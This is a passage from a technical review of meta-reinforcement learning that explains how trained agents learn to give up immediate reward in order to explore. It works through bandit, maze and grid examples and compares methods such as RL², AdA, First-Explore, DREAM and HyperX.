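Here r(j) is the reward at step j, the sum runs from step i to the end of the trial, and χ(j) is 0 in an exploration episode and 1 in any other. The update still includes the actions of the exploration episodes, but it credits them only with reward from the later, non-exploration episodes. In their experiments, Stadie and colleagues set aside three exploration episodes and measured performance on the fourth and fifth. They present the method as less principled than their other proposal and say only that they hope it leads the network to explore more widely.

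Whether masking suits a problem depends on whether early failures matter. Breaking plates does no harm when a robot practises in simulation, but it does when the robot is cooking in a customer's kitchen. Beck and colleagues add that risks that go wrong during a free exploration period waste training resources. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, count every episode by default when training language models to search for answers, and mask some episodes in a variant.

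Other objectives fall between these. *MAGE* (2026), another method for language-model agents, rewards each episode for its improvement over the one before. In a trial of two episodes with returns R₁ and R₂, the first episode's reward is R₁ and the second's is R₂ − R₁. With a cross-episode discount of γ, the total is (1 − γ) × R₁ + γ × R₂. At a discount of 0.6, losing a point in the first episode lowers the total by only 0.4, because a poor start makes the later improvement larger. At a discount of 1, the first episode's return cancels out and only the last episode counts.

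### Breaking the link between episodes

Training favours giving up immediate reward to learn only if the agent's memory persists between episodes and the return includes reward from later episodes. The memory lets the agent use what it learned, and the longer return gives the earlier choice credit for the reward that follows.

Suppose the designers keep the two-episode return but clear the agent's memory after the first episode. The agent then starts the second episode with its initial belief, regardless of what the display showed, and its best choice there is the safe arm. Pulling the display arm first gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, while pulling the safe arm first gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The second episode's reward still counts, but it no longer depends on the first pull.

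For the same reason, many attempts at one task are not enough. Jiang and colleagues compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using 24 attempts per task in each update for both. In ordinary training the attempts are independent, so nothing the agent discovers in one can help it in another. Their method groups the attempts into eight trials of up to three, and the agent begins each attempt with a record of the earlier ones in the same trial.

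Rentschler and Roberts tested the role of memory by shortening the context of their bandit agent. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always choosing the best arm, it scored between 0.55 and 0.79 with contexts of 64 tokens or more (a token is a small unit of input, such as part of an action or a reward), but −0.05 with 32 tokens. They conclude that exploration disappears without memory, but total reward is weak evidence for that because an agent that forgets what it finds would score badly even if it explored as much as before.

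Cutting off the return at the end of each episode has the opposite effect on the example. The agent still remembers what the display showed and would use it, but a first pull on the display arm is credited with 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the safe arm. On the batch of 1,000 trials, the update lowers the share of display pulls from 20% to about 19.7%. This cut is easy to make by accident, because ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that no reward follows the end of an episode. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* therefore specifies that memory must carry over between attempts and that the discount at the boundary must not be zero.

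Agents can still explore when training gives them no incentive to give up immediate reward. Rentschler and Roberts found this in bandit agents trained with γ at 0. The same change did more harm in a grid world where the agent had to find its way to a goal across several steps, with a score of 0.41 at γ = 0 and 0.67 at γ = 0.9. They explain the bandit result by proposing that the network does something close to Thompson sampling. Adding a display arm would be a sharper test of that explanation, because Thompson sampling never pulls such an arm, but their bandits didn't have one.

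A third break is harder to see because the later reward counts and the agent can adapt, but the actions that made the adaptation possible get no credit for it. This happens in methods whose inner loop changes a copy of the weights and uses no memory. The best-known example is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which collects one or more episodes, adjusts the weights with a small learning step, and then collects more episodes with the adjusted weights. The outer loop trains the initial weights so that the later episodes go well.

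Stadie and colleagues pointed out that the usual way of computing this update improves how the agent learns from its early episodes but gives it no credit for choosing actions that produced useful data. They added a term that multiplies the later return by the gradient of the early actions' log-probability. RL² does this automatically because it treats all the actions of a trial as one sequence. According to *MAME* (2019), theirs was the first attempt to assign this credit in methods based on MAML, and Rothfuss and colleagues later refined it.

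Beck and colleagues report that researchers often leave out the terms that account for how early actions affect the data used in later learning. Leaving them out biases the update, which sometimes hurts performance, but the terms are very noisy, and the noise often hurts performance more than the bias does. Stadie and colleagues expected their extra term to make the agent explore more, but they acknowledge that it "remains an open question" whether this is the right way to understand the term.

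## What have trained agents been observed to do?

Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on an eleven-armed bandit in which the most useful arm to pull first usually pays the least. Each trial lasts five pulls, and every arm's payout stays fixed within a trial. Nine ordinary arms pay 1. A target arm, whose position changes at random from trial to trial, pays 5. The eleventh arm pays a tenth of the target's number, between 0.1 and 1, so a payout of 0.2 means that the second arm is the target.

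Before the first pull, the agent can't tell the target from the nine ordinary arms, so each of those ten arms pays (5 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.4 on average. The informative arm pays 0.55 on average. Pulling it first gives up 0.85, but the agent can then pull the target four times, for an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 over the trial. An agent that instead tries the other arms one by one until it hits the target collects 11 on average. Wang and colleagues trained the network with a discount of 0.8 per pull, which reduces the totals to about 12.4 for pulling the informative arm first and 6.8 for trying the other arms one by one.

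The network learned the better strategy, pulling the informative arm once at the start and the target on every pull after that. Thompson sampling, which Wang and colleagues supplied with the true odds, tried the possible targets one at a time and stayed with the target once it found it. It never pulls the informative arm, just as it never pulled the display arm in the earlier example. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to the estimate of any arm it has rarely tried, did worse than Thompson sampling because it went on to untried arms even after it had found the target. With eleven arms and five pulls, it had no pulls left to use what it found.

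A myopic agent would play this bandit exactly as Thompson sampling does, because an untried arm has the highest expected payout until the target is found. The network's first pull therefore differs from what either would do. That pull meets three of the four conditions in the working definition, because it gives up expected reward, reveals the target and raises the return from the next four pulls.

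The experiment doesn't test whether exploration fades when no later episodes remain. One pull of the informative arm gives the network all the information it needs, so it has no reason to explore again however many pulls remain. The informative arm was also the same in every trial, so training could have produced a fixed habit of pulling it first.

The same bandit would allow a proper test. An experimenter could force the agent to pull one ordinary arm once in some trials and four times in others. Because repeated pulls of an arm pay the same amount, the agent would know the same thing in both cases, but it would have four pulls left after one forced pull and one left after four. An agent that invests in information would pull the informative arm with four pulls left. With one left, it would pull an untried arm, worth about 1.44, instead of the informative arm, worth about 0.55.

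Agents don't always have to give up reward to learn quickly. Wang and colleagues also adapted a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, only one of which hid food. Their agent chose between two unfamiliar images up to ten times, earning +1 for one image and −1 for the other. From the second choice on, a successfully trained agent always picked the rewarded image, whichever it had picked first. Both images are worth 0 on average before the first choice, so the agent learns from that choice without giving up any expected reward.

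### Two attempts at a maze

The maze agent of Duan and colleagues takes shorter routes on its second attempt, which shows that it learns the maze. This doesn't show that it gives up reward on its first attempt in order to learn. In this respect, the result is closer to the monkey result than to the eleven-armed bandit result.

The two-attempt agent took an average of 52.4 steps on its first attempt. If an agent trained on single attempts took clearly fewer, that would mean the two-attempt agent was giving up time to learn the layout. Duan and colleagues did not report this comparison, so their results don't settle the question.

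An agent trained on two attempts at each 5 × 5 maze was also tested on 9 × 9 mazes, where its average successful route fell from 180.1 steps on the first attempt to 151.8 on the second. The second route was as short as the first or shorter in 71.4% of these mazes, compared with 91.7% of the small ones. When the agent was given five attempts in the small mazes, its routes averaged 39.1 steps on the second attempt, then 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 on the third, fourth and fifth. It kept most of its improvement over the first attempt but didn't use the extra attempts to find shorter routes.

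These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights.

### Many attempts in a 3D world

AdA (short for "Adaptive Agent"), the agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, faces much harder problems. It sees a simulated 3D world through a first-person camera and has to reach a goal, such as holding a black cube. Often the object it needs doesn't exist at the start. Hidden rules determine which objects turn into others when they come together, and some combinations destroy the objects involved and make the task unsolvable until the next attempt. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. AdA trained on trials of up to six attempts, and the researchers tested it on up to thirteen.

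The agent's early attempts look like experiments. On a task where one combination of objects leads to the solution and another to a dead end, it tries out pairs until it reaches one or the other. In later attempts, it uses what it learned to gather the right objects more directly. On more than 80% of 1,000 new test tasks, its score on the last attempt rose with the number of attempts. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as a pool of 100 human players.

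The researchers tested whether the agent gives up reward on its first attempt to learn for later ones. The agent is told how many attempts remain, so it could explore more boldly when it has more of them. The researchers compared its first-attempt scores in trials of one attempt and trials of eight, and found them almost identical across the whole range of tasks.

This result alone could also come from an agent that explores too much on every first attempt, even when there is no second. That is unlikely, because when only one attempt was available, the agent scored as well as one trained only on single attempts. It therefore seems to play its first attempt about as well as a myopic agent would, however many attempts follow. However, eight attempts is more than the agent had in training, so six would have been a cleaner test.

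One of their two explanations is that this is the best way to play these tasks. An agent that doesn't know how to make the black cube earns nothing until it finds out, so trying combinations is the best way both to score on the current attempt and to prepare for the next. An agent could sacrifice immediate reward in a task that offered a small, uncertain reward straight away and a large, reliable one later to an agent that had spent its first attempt exploring.

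The other explanation is that training made the agent myopic. It learned from the rewards of every attempt, not only the last, and a discount below 1 at every step reduced the value of reward in later attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly encourage the agent to give up early reward and may have discouraged it.

Norman and Clune cite the finding as evidence that the agent "always maximized current episode return", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The scores show no sacrifice on average over the test tasks, but the researchers didn't work out the best possible first attempt on each task, so they couldn't show that the agent achieved it.

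AdA can also use information that it did nothing to obtain. In one test, a better-trained agent controlled the avatar for the whole first attempt while AdA only received the observations. AdA then scored higher on later attempts than it did without the demonstration, although it had given up no reward to get this information.

### A language model trained on random play

Rentschler and Roberts investigated which conditions an agent needs to explore when its only goal is reward. They started from Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion weights, and trained a small set of additional weights to predict the value of each action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, with no added randomness.

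All the training data came from random play, so the agent never had to discover exploratory actions itself. For each action in the data, the method, called Q-learning, pushes the prediction towards a target. At the end of an episode the target is

target = r + γ × maxₐ Q(h′, a)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the cross-episode discount, and Q(h′, a) is the network's prediction for action a once its history h′ includes the latest result. If a pull reveals a good arm, the highest of these predictions rises, which raises the target for that pull. The formula has the same form as the equation for the Bayes-optimal policy, but uses the network's record of past events in place of an exact belief.

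Rentschler and Roberts used two kinds of task. One was a three-armed bandit, in which each pull either gave a reward or didn't. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Reaching the goal in t steps gives a reward of 1/t, so a five-step route earns 0.2 and a ten-step route earns 0.1. They scaled all scores so that random play gets 0 and an agent that already knows the task gets 1.

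They first varied how often each task repeats by changing the average length of a trial.

| Average episodes per trial | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, ε-greedy | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.050 |

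They conclude that exploration needs tasks that repeat. But any agent would score about 0 on the bandit task in the bottom row, because no policy can beat random choice when every trial is a single pull and no arm looks better than another. The low score shows that there was nothing to gain by exploring, so it isn't evidence that the agent stopped exploring.

Next they varied the agent's memory by changing the length of its context, with trials of 30 episodes on average.

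| Context in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not tested |

Frozen Lake needs far more memory than a bandit because each episode takes many steps instead of one pull. These scores don't show whether the agents with short memories had stopped exploring.

### What the total reward leaves out

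Rentschler and Roberts argue that an agent's total reward is the best measure of how far it gives up immediate reward for information, because an agent that doesn't explore will settle for whatever it happens to find and score badly.

Beating Thompson sampling on a short bandit problem is weak evidence that an agent gives up immediate reward, because a greedy rule can do it too. Duan and colleagues compared a trained network with Thompson sampling and a greedy rule that always pulls the arm with the highest estimated payout, and so never gives up expected reward. With five arms and 10 pulls, the greedy rule averaged 6.6 points, Thompson sampling 5.7 and the network 6.7. With 100 pulls, they averaged 74.8, 74.7 and 78.7. Thompson sampling clearly beat the greedy rule only at 500 pulls, by 402.0 to 380.6. Trials in the bandit of Rentschler and Roberts averaged at most 30 pulls, so an agent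 could beat Thompson sampling there without giving up expected reward.

The greedy rule does well because it explores by accident. Duan and colleagues started every arm with an estimate of 1/2, based on one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the first pull fails, that arm's estimate drops to 1/3, and the greedy rule moves to an untried arm because its estimate is still 1/2.

A trained agent can also gain by exploring less. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out that a trained agent can beat the Gittins index in short trials by exploiting sooner. In Duan and colleagues' results, the network collected 6.8 points with 50 arms and 10 pulls, compared with 6.5 for the Gittins index.

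In an ordinary bandit, sacrifices of immediate reward are small and easy to miss. Suppose an arm has paid out on five of nine pulls, and all payout rates from 0 to 1 were equally likely at the start. The best estimate of that arm's payout rate is 6/11, or about 0.55, and the best estimate for an untried arm is 0.5. An agent that switches to the untried arm therefore gives up about 0.05 in expected reward on that pull. To detect this, an experimenter would have to compare each choice with the estimates the agent could have formed at that moment, which Rentschler and Roberts didn't do.

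Frozen Lake would be a better test, but only after the agent has found the goal. Before then it has no reward to lose, so even a myopic agent would search. Once it knows a ten-step route, it can take the certain 0.1 or risk it by looking for a shorter route. Rentschler and Roberts describe some runs in which the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. A myopic agent would do this, but so would an investing agent that judged a shorter route unlikely.

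The paper also maps where the agent spent its time over ten runs in one grid. In the first three episodes, the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the one below it, and none at the goal. From the eighth episode on, it spent 2.1% of its steps at the goal. The paper describes the early pattern as wide exploration, but much of it looks like hesitation.

### The random episodes in the agent's memory

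Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the agent's context with episodes of random play. Their description doesn't make clear whether these episodes came from the environment under test. If they did, the agent would start with observations of every arm or of the squares around the start, and its score would show how well it uses information it didn't have to collect, as when AdA watched a demonstration.

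The agent's behaviour suggests that the random episodes came from other environments. In the Frozen Lake runs, two holes were next to the starting square, so random play there would have revealed them quickly. But the agent spent 9.1% of its steps in holes during the first three episodes and only 0.2% from the eighth episode on. In one version of the bandit, its choices were close to random at first and became consistent later, which would be odd if it already knew the best arm. This evidence is indirect, and a direct test would start with an empty context.

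### Exploration with the discount at zero

Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear when they set the cross-episode discount to zero, but it persisted in the bandit. They don't report a bandit score for this condition.

They call their explanation pseudo-Thompson sampling. With the discount at zero, the network estimates the payout of each arm. If it always predicted an arm's average payout, the agent would follow the greedy rule. But if its predictions varied with irrelevant details of the context, and varied more when the agent had seen little evidence, they would act like random guesses from the range of plausible payouts, and choosing the arm with the highest guess is Thompson sampling.

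When a trained agent was run repeatedly on the same bandit, each time with different random episodes in its context, its early choices looked random and its later ones didn't. Other research suggests that transformers can produce pseudo-random outputs that depend on their context.

The greedy rule could produce the same pattern. At the start, all three arms have the same expected payout, so tiny prediction errors would decide which one the agent pulls, and these errors would differ between contexts. As evidence accumulates, the estimated payouts diverge and the errors stop affecting the choice. The greedy rule also scores well in short trials, so the good performance at a discount of zero isn't evidence for Thompson sampling over the greedy rule.

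An experimenter could tell the greedy rule from Thompson sampling by looking, across many contexts, at moments when one arm is slightly ahead. The greedy rule would nearly always pull that arm, while Thompson sampling would often pull another.

Neither kind of exploration counts as investment. The greedy rule fails the first condition because it never gives up expected reward, and Thompson sampling fails the fourth because its choices don't depend on how many episodes remain.

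In Frozen Lake, setting the discount to zero reduced the score from 0.670 to 0.408. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that random guesses become a poor substitute for real credit when the agent has to estimate rewards many steps away. The agent still did much better than random play, because it could remember holes and routes from earlier episodes and still received credit for reaching the goal within an episode.

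The gap of 0.26 is the best sign in Rentschler and Roberts's study that credit from later episodes changes what an agent does. If the extra reward came from investment, the agent trained with a discount of 0.9 should collect less than the agent with a discount of zero in early episodes and more in later ones. They report only the overall average for the agent with a discount of zero, which doesn't show whether this happened.

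## Why do many agents never learn to make the sacrifice?

Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on records of random play, so it always had examples of exploration to learn from. Most agents learn from their own play. If such an agent stops exploring early in training, it no longer generates the experience it needs to learn what exploring is good for.

Norman and Clune describe how this happens. At the start of training, the agent's weights are random, so it can't use what it finds. For example, it may discover the best arm of a bandit and then pull a different one. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward, and the outer loop makes exploring less likely. Because the agent then rarely explores, it gets little practice at using information and never becomes good at it, so exploring remains a bad choice.

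Norman and Clune call a task "deceptive" if exploring lowers total reward until the agent can reliably use what it finds.

### How reliable the agent has to be

In the two-arm bandit, the safe arm gives 0.5 and the uncertain arm gives 1 on 30% of tasks and 0 on the rest. The earlier calculations assumed that the agent always acts correctly on the result of its test. Suppose instead that after one test it picks the better arm with probability q in each later episode. The better arm gives 1 on a good task and 0.5 on a bad one, while the worse arm gives 0.5 and 0. Its average reward in each later episode is

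0.3 × (q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5) + 0.7 × (q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0) = 0.15 + 0.5q

Over a trial of n episodes, an agent that tests first collects 0.3 + (n − 1) × (0.15 + 0.5q), and an agent that always pulls the safe arm collects 0.5n. Testing collects more over three episodes only if q is above 0.9, and over ten only if q is above about 0.74.

| After the test, the agent | q | Total over 3 episodes | Total over 10 episodes |
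|---|---|---|---|
| picks an arm by coin flip | 0.5 | 1.10 | 3.90 |
| ignores the result and pulls the safe arm | 0.7 | 1.30 | 4.80 |
| usually picks the better arm | 0.9 | 1.50 | 5.70 |
| always picks the better arm | 1 | 1.60 | 6.15 |
| (never tests, always pulls the safe arm) | – | 1.50 | 5.00 |

An agent that ignores the test result and always picks the safe arm has q = 0.7, because the safe arm is better on 70% of tasks. A longer trial lowers the reliability the agent needs, but it also increases the reward lost by using the information poorly. An agent that picks an arm at random after testing earns 0.4 less than one that always plays the safe arm over three episodes, and 1.1 less over ten.

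The outer loop compares the reward from each action with what the agent usually gets, not with what the safe arm gives. If an untrained agent pulls arms at random, its later choices don't depend on the result of the first pull, so testing the uncertain arm first loses 0.2 and gains nothing. Early training therefore discourages the test.

The same updates also train the later choices. Once the uncertain arm has given 1, pulling it again earns 0.5 more than switching to the safe arm, so the agent gradually learns in the outer loop to stay with it. The two effects compete. At first, half of the first pulls are tests, and 15% of trials start with a reward of 1. If the share of tests falls to 2%, only 0.6% of trials start that way, and the agent has almost nothing left to learn exploitation from.

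Training sometimes gets past this. The network of Wang and colleagues learned to pull the informative arm of their eleven-armed bandit, although that pull gives up 0.85. The payoffs there are much more forgiving of mistakes. An agent that hits the target on a share q of its four later pulls, and otherwise pulls an ordinary arm, collects 0.55 + 4 × (1 + 4q). That beats the 11 points from trying arms one by one when q is above about 0.4. An agent can therefore gain from the information even if it uses it poorly, which may be why the network learned to look for it.

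### Three misleading domains

Norman and Clune tested three existing methods, RL², VariBAD and HyperX, on tasks designed to be misleading. VariBAD trains a separate component to estimate which task the agent is facing and passes the estimate to the policy. HyperX, introduced by Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020) in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, adds exploration bonuses to VariBAD. Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, has separate explore and exploit policies. They trained each method five times in each domain.

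The first domain is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives 0.5, so pulling it teaches the agent nothing. The average reward of every other arm comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each pull adds some noise. An untried arm therefore gives 0 on average, half a point less than the first arm, but the best of the nine gives about 1.5 on average.

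Four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the first arm and scored exactly 50. All five runs averaged 56.1, so the remaining run scored about 80. First-Explore averaged 127.7. Its reward per pull stayed near zero for roughly the first ten pulls and then jumped close to the best possible.

Norman and Clune then lowered the first arm's payout from 0.5 to 0, so that trying the other arms gave up nothing. The score of RL² rose to 117.9. Agents trained with the 0.5 payout had collected less than half as much, even though a higher guaranteed payout can't hurt an agent that already knows how to explore.

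The second domain, the dark treasure room, is a 9 × 9 grid with eight hidden objects. The agent sees only its own coordinates and gets ten episodes of nine steps each. Each object's value is drawn uniformly from −4 to 2, so the agent loses 1 on average by touching an unknown object. One object in three is positive, and the positive ones are worth 1 on average. An agent that returns only to positive objects therefore gains about 0.33 per later episode for each object it has tried, and it needs more than three later episodes to come out ahead.

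RL² and VariBAD rarely moved and averaged 0.2, while First-Explore averaged 2.0. In a version where every object is worth between 0 and 2, all three baselines moved around and collected at least 7.2.

In the third domain, the maze with three goals, touching an untried goal lowers reward by 0.4 on average. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot in all five runs, so they never touched a goal and scored 0. First-Explore scored 0.47.

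| Average total reward | Bandit, first arm gives 0.5 | Bandit, first arm gives 0 | Treasure room, −4 to 2 | Treasure room, 0 to 2 | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |

The best evidence for the trap comes from comparing how each baseline behaves on two versions of the same task. Only the rewards differ between the two bandits, and between the two treasure rooms, yet the agents explore in one version and barely explore in the other. The maze has no second version, so some of the failure there may come from the difficulty of seeing and navigating. The bandit result comes from RL² alone, because VariBAD and HyperX did so badly on both versions that Norman and Clune left them out.

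The trap also appears in milder conditions. When Norman and Clune raised the lowest object value in the treasure room from −4 to about −2.8, an agent needed little more than one return visit to make trying an object worthwhile. First-Explore averaged 4.4, and the best baseline, HyperX, 0.8.

Norman and Clune write that the baselines fail "regardless of how long they are trained". The treasure room results support this: RL² and VariBAD settled on standing still almost immediately, and a HyperX run ten times as long also ended up standing still. The bandit results support it less well, because RL² was still improving after ten hours. When Norman and Clune extended its training to 40 hours, one run in five found something better than the first arm. No other group seems to have published a replication.

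### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

First-Explore removes the early loss from the training of exploration. Its two policies share one transformer and differ only in the last layer. During training they take turns on the same task:

1. The explore policy plays an episode, which goes into the agent's memory.
2. The exploit policy reads the memory and plays one episode of its own. The agent doesn't keep this episode.
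3. The explore policy plays again with everything it has found so far, and the cycle repeats.

Training then uses only the good episodes, making the network more likely to repeat their actions. An exploit episode is good if its return is at least as high as the best exploit return so far on that task. An explore episode is good if the exploit episode right after it beats that best return.

In the two-arm bandit, suppose the best exploit return so far is 0.5 and the exploit policy still ignores what the explore policy has found. The next exploit pull earns 1 only if the exploit policy happens to choose the uncertain arm on a good task. This is equally likely whichever arm the explore policy pulled, so training does not favour either arm for the explore policy. RL² would already be learning to avoid the uncertain arm. Once the exploit policy begins to respond to a reward of 1, exploring with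 the uncertain arm leads to more improvements than exploring with the safe arm, so training starts to favour exploring with the uncertain arm.

After training, Norman and Clune choose k, the number of episodes the agent explores before it starts to exploit. Early losses count only at this last step, when the agent already knows how to use information.

First-Explore's combined agent can do better than one episode of perfect exploration would allow. In the treasure room, an agent that visits nine new squares in its first episode finds 8/9 of an object on average. If it then returns to the good objects without a mistake, it can collect a reward of at most 8/9 × (−1 + 9 × 1/3) = 1.78. First-Explore explored for two episodes and collected 2.0.

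In the maze, most of the gap between First-Explore and perfect play comes from the fixed switching point. A trial there has four episodes. Trying a new goal in the first episode is worth −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5 on average, because the agent can return to a good goal three times. A new goal is worth −0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.2 in the second episode and −0.1 in the third. The best agent tries a second goal only if the first was bad, which gives 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64. An agent that always explores for one episode gets at most 0.5, and one that always explores for two gets at most 0.22. First-Explore's score of 0.47 is close to the most that any fixed switching point allows. Norman and Clune suggest training a classifier to decide when to switch.

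The experiments don't show how much of First-Explore's advantage comes from separating the policies. First-Explore also differs from the baselines in its network and training rule, and it outperformed them even on the tasks that weren't misleading.

Using two policies is an old idea, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* lists several methods that do so. In *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, a separate "advisor" chooses the agent's exploratory actions and is trained on the reward from the agent's whole time on a task. The agent exploits with a standard learning algorithm such as Q-learning, so training the advisor doesn't have to wait for exploitation to emerge from scratch. The designers also fix how often the agent explores, so training can't switch exploration off.

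### What First-Explore gives up

First-Explore credits an exploratory episode based only on the exploit episode that directly follows it, so exploring now in order to explore better later earns no credit. Norman and Clune give the example of a person who explores a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking in a spiral on the first day covers as much ground as possible, but on later days the person has to cross that ground again to reach anything new. Exploring one quarter of the plain each day covers just as much on the first day and avoids the repetition, but First-Explore's training does not favour it. Norman and Clune propose crediting each exploratory episode with a weighted sum of all later exploit episodes, as a discounted return does.

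The second limitation is a safety problem. The explore policy isn't trained on its own reward, so penalties don't teach it to avoid harmful actions. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries a new recipe in someone's home and makes mistakes that damage the kitchen or endanger people, even though its reward function penalises such mistakes.

Suppose the uncertain arm in the two-arm bandit took away 10 points on bad tasks. The explore policy would still pull it. The final choice of k accounts for the loss, but it can only shorten the exploration, not replace a harmful test with a harmless one. Even if the bandit also had the display arm, which reveals the same information for a sacrifice of 0.1, the explore policy's training would not favour that arm over the uncertain one.

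Norman and Clune suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's training. They think an agent trained this way might adapt more safely than one trained with standard reinforcement learning, because it would start a new task already inclined to avoid dangerous actions. They haven't tested this. The penalty would also bring back some of the pressure against exploring that using separate policies removes.

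### When early reward doesn't count

Part of this problem was known before Norman and Clune called it "previously unrecognized". *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes a "chicken-and-egg problem". A robot chef has a reason to look for ingredients only if it can cook with them, and it can learn to cook only once it finds them. In that work, reward in the first episode of a trial isn't counted, so agents sacrifice nothing by exploring, but they still get stuck. Norman and Clune add the effect of early losses, which discourage the agent from exploring before its exploitation has improved.

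A small bandit in the 2020 paper shows that the problem arises even when exploring loses no early reward. In the free episode, only one arm reveals which task the agent is on. In the next episode, a single arm gives a reward of 1, and the task determines which. Until the agent learns to use this information, the revealing arm looks no better than the rest. An agent that picks random arms with probability ε then tries the revealing arm only about once in A/ε trials, where A is the number of arms. With eight arms and an ε of 0.1, that is once in 80 trials.

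The paper's solution, DREAM, gives every training task an identification number. The exploit policy receives an encoding of this number, so it can learn what to do on each task before any exploration has happened. On the two-arm bandit, it would learn to pull the uncertain arm on the good task and the safe arm on the bad one. Training also penalises information in the encoding, which removes whatever the exploit policy doesn't need.

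The explore policy then learns to recover that encoding. At each step, a second network predicts the encoding from what the agent has seen, and the explore policy receives a reward for each improvement in the prediction, minus a small penalty per step. At test time the agent has no identification number, so the exploit policy uses the prediction. For a simple class of problems, the paper proves that DREAM needs fewer trials than RL², by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

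One test takes place in a grid where four coloured buses lead to different corners, and the destinations change from task to task. A map on the grid shows where each bus goes. DREAM's agent visited the map in the free episode and then rode the right bus. Agents trained with two of the methods that learn exploration and exploitation together never looked at the map and walked to the goal. In a version with extra, useless buses, DREAM's agent spent its free episode riding them when it was trained without the stripping.

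Some agents in another test behaved much like the spinning agents in the maze. In a 3D room, a sign gives the colour of the object to collect. Collecting the right object earns 1, and collecting the wrong one loses 1. Only DREAM's agent learned to walk around a barrier and read the sign. The agents that learned exploration and exploitation together stayed away from all the objects and scored close to 0.

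Norman and Clune point out that DREAM also has drawbacks, since it needs the identification numbers during training and gets no information from a new number until it has practised on that task. They argue that it therefore can't carry skills over from one training task to the next, which may make it hard to use where every training environment is unique. DREAM no longer relies on the numbers at test time and can handle unfamiliar tasks. In a cooking test, where the agent has to find out which fridge holds which ingredient, it came close to the best possible return on a problem it hadn't trained on. Norman and Clune discuss DREAM only in an appendix and didn't run it on their three domains.

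*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) goes further and trains an agent only to find things out. The agent earns nothing until its last step, when its reward is the probability it assigns to the most likely hypothesis. If the only question on the two-arm bandit were whether the task is good, an agent would earn 1 after pulling the uncertain arm and 0.7 after pulling only the safe arm. The agent is therefore rewarded for exploring even before it has learned to exploit what it finds. But when two tests are equally informative, it has no reason to choose the one that gives up less of the task's own reward.

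### Bonuses that fade

HyperX uses a single policy and gives it extra reward for exploring during training. Zintgraf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exploration. The agent has to explore each new task, and during training it also has to try different ways of exploring tasks. The second kind fails in the trap because the agent settles on one way of acting before it has tried better ones.

HyperX uses two bonuses to prevent this. The first rewards the agent for reaching combinations of position and belief it has rarely reached before. Early in training, the agent's beliefs are too inaccurate for this bonus to be very useful, so the second rewards it for reaching places where its predictions of the task are still wrong. Both bonuses shrink to zero by the end of training, so the final policy is meant to maximise only the task reward.

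A novelty bonus for beliefs as well as positions helps when the agent has to return to a familiar place. In one grid, a goal in the middle room unlocks a better one in a side room, which unlocks the best one back in the middle room. An agent with a novelty bonus for positions alone stopped at the second goal because it had already seen the middle room. With HyperX, the middle room counted as new again once the agent's belief had changed, and the agent found the third goal.

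Zintgraf and colleagues also report a success that seems to contradict Norman and Clune. In their Treasure Mountain task, treasure lies somewhere on a circle of tall grass, and the agent can either search the grass or climb a mountain to see where the treasure is. The agent loses some reward with every step, and more with steps on the mountain. HyperX learned to climb in all ten training runs, while VariBAD, RL² and a third method always learned to search the grass. The climb is a sacrifice within one episode, so it isn't investment under the working definition, but it is hard to learn for the same reason.

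The bonus has to keep the agent exploring until it has learned to exploit what it finds. On Treasure Mountain, the agent lost little extra reward by climbing, and once it could see the treasure, it only had to walk there. In the treasure room, the agent loses a full point on average with each new object, and it has to remember many squares. The HyperX agent never learned to return to good objects there, and as the bonus shrank, it learned to stay still to avoid losing points on bad ones. Norman and Clune conclude that HyperX mainly solves the problem of reward that is too rare, and that the total reward in a misleading task can still discourage exploring. They tried other settings for the baselines there without improvement, but a larger or slower-fading bonus might still help.

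Rare reward can make an agent fail even if it interprets evidence perfectly. Zintgraf and colleagues trained a simulated robot that had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. It received a small penalty for effort and no reward until it was well away from its starting point. They gave one agent the exact belief about the direction, so it would know the right one as soon as it saw any reward. That agent scored −3.0, but 824 when they added a bonus for reaching new combinations of position and belief.

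### Practice without penalties

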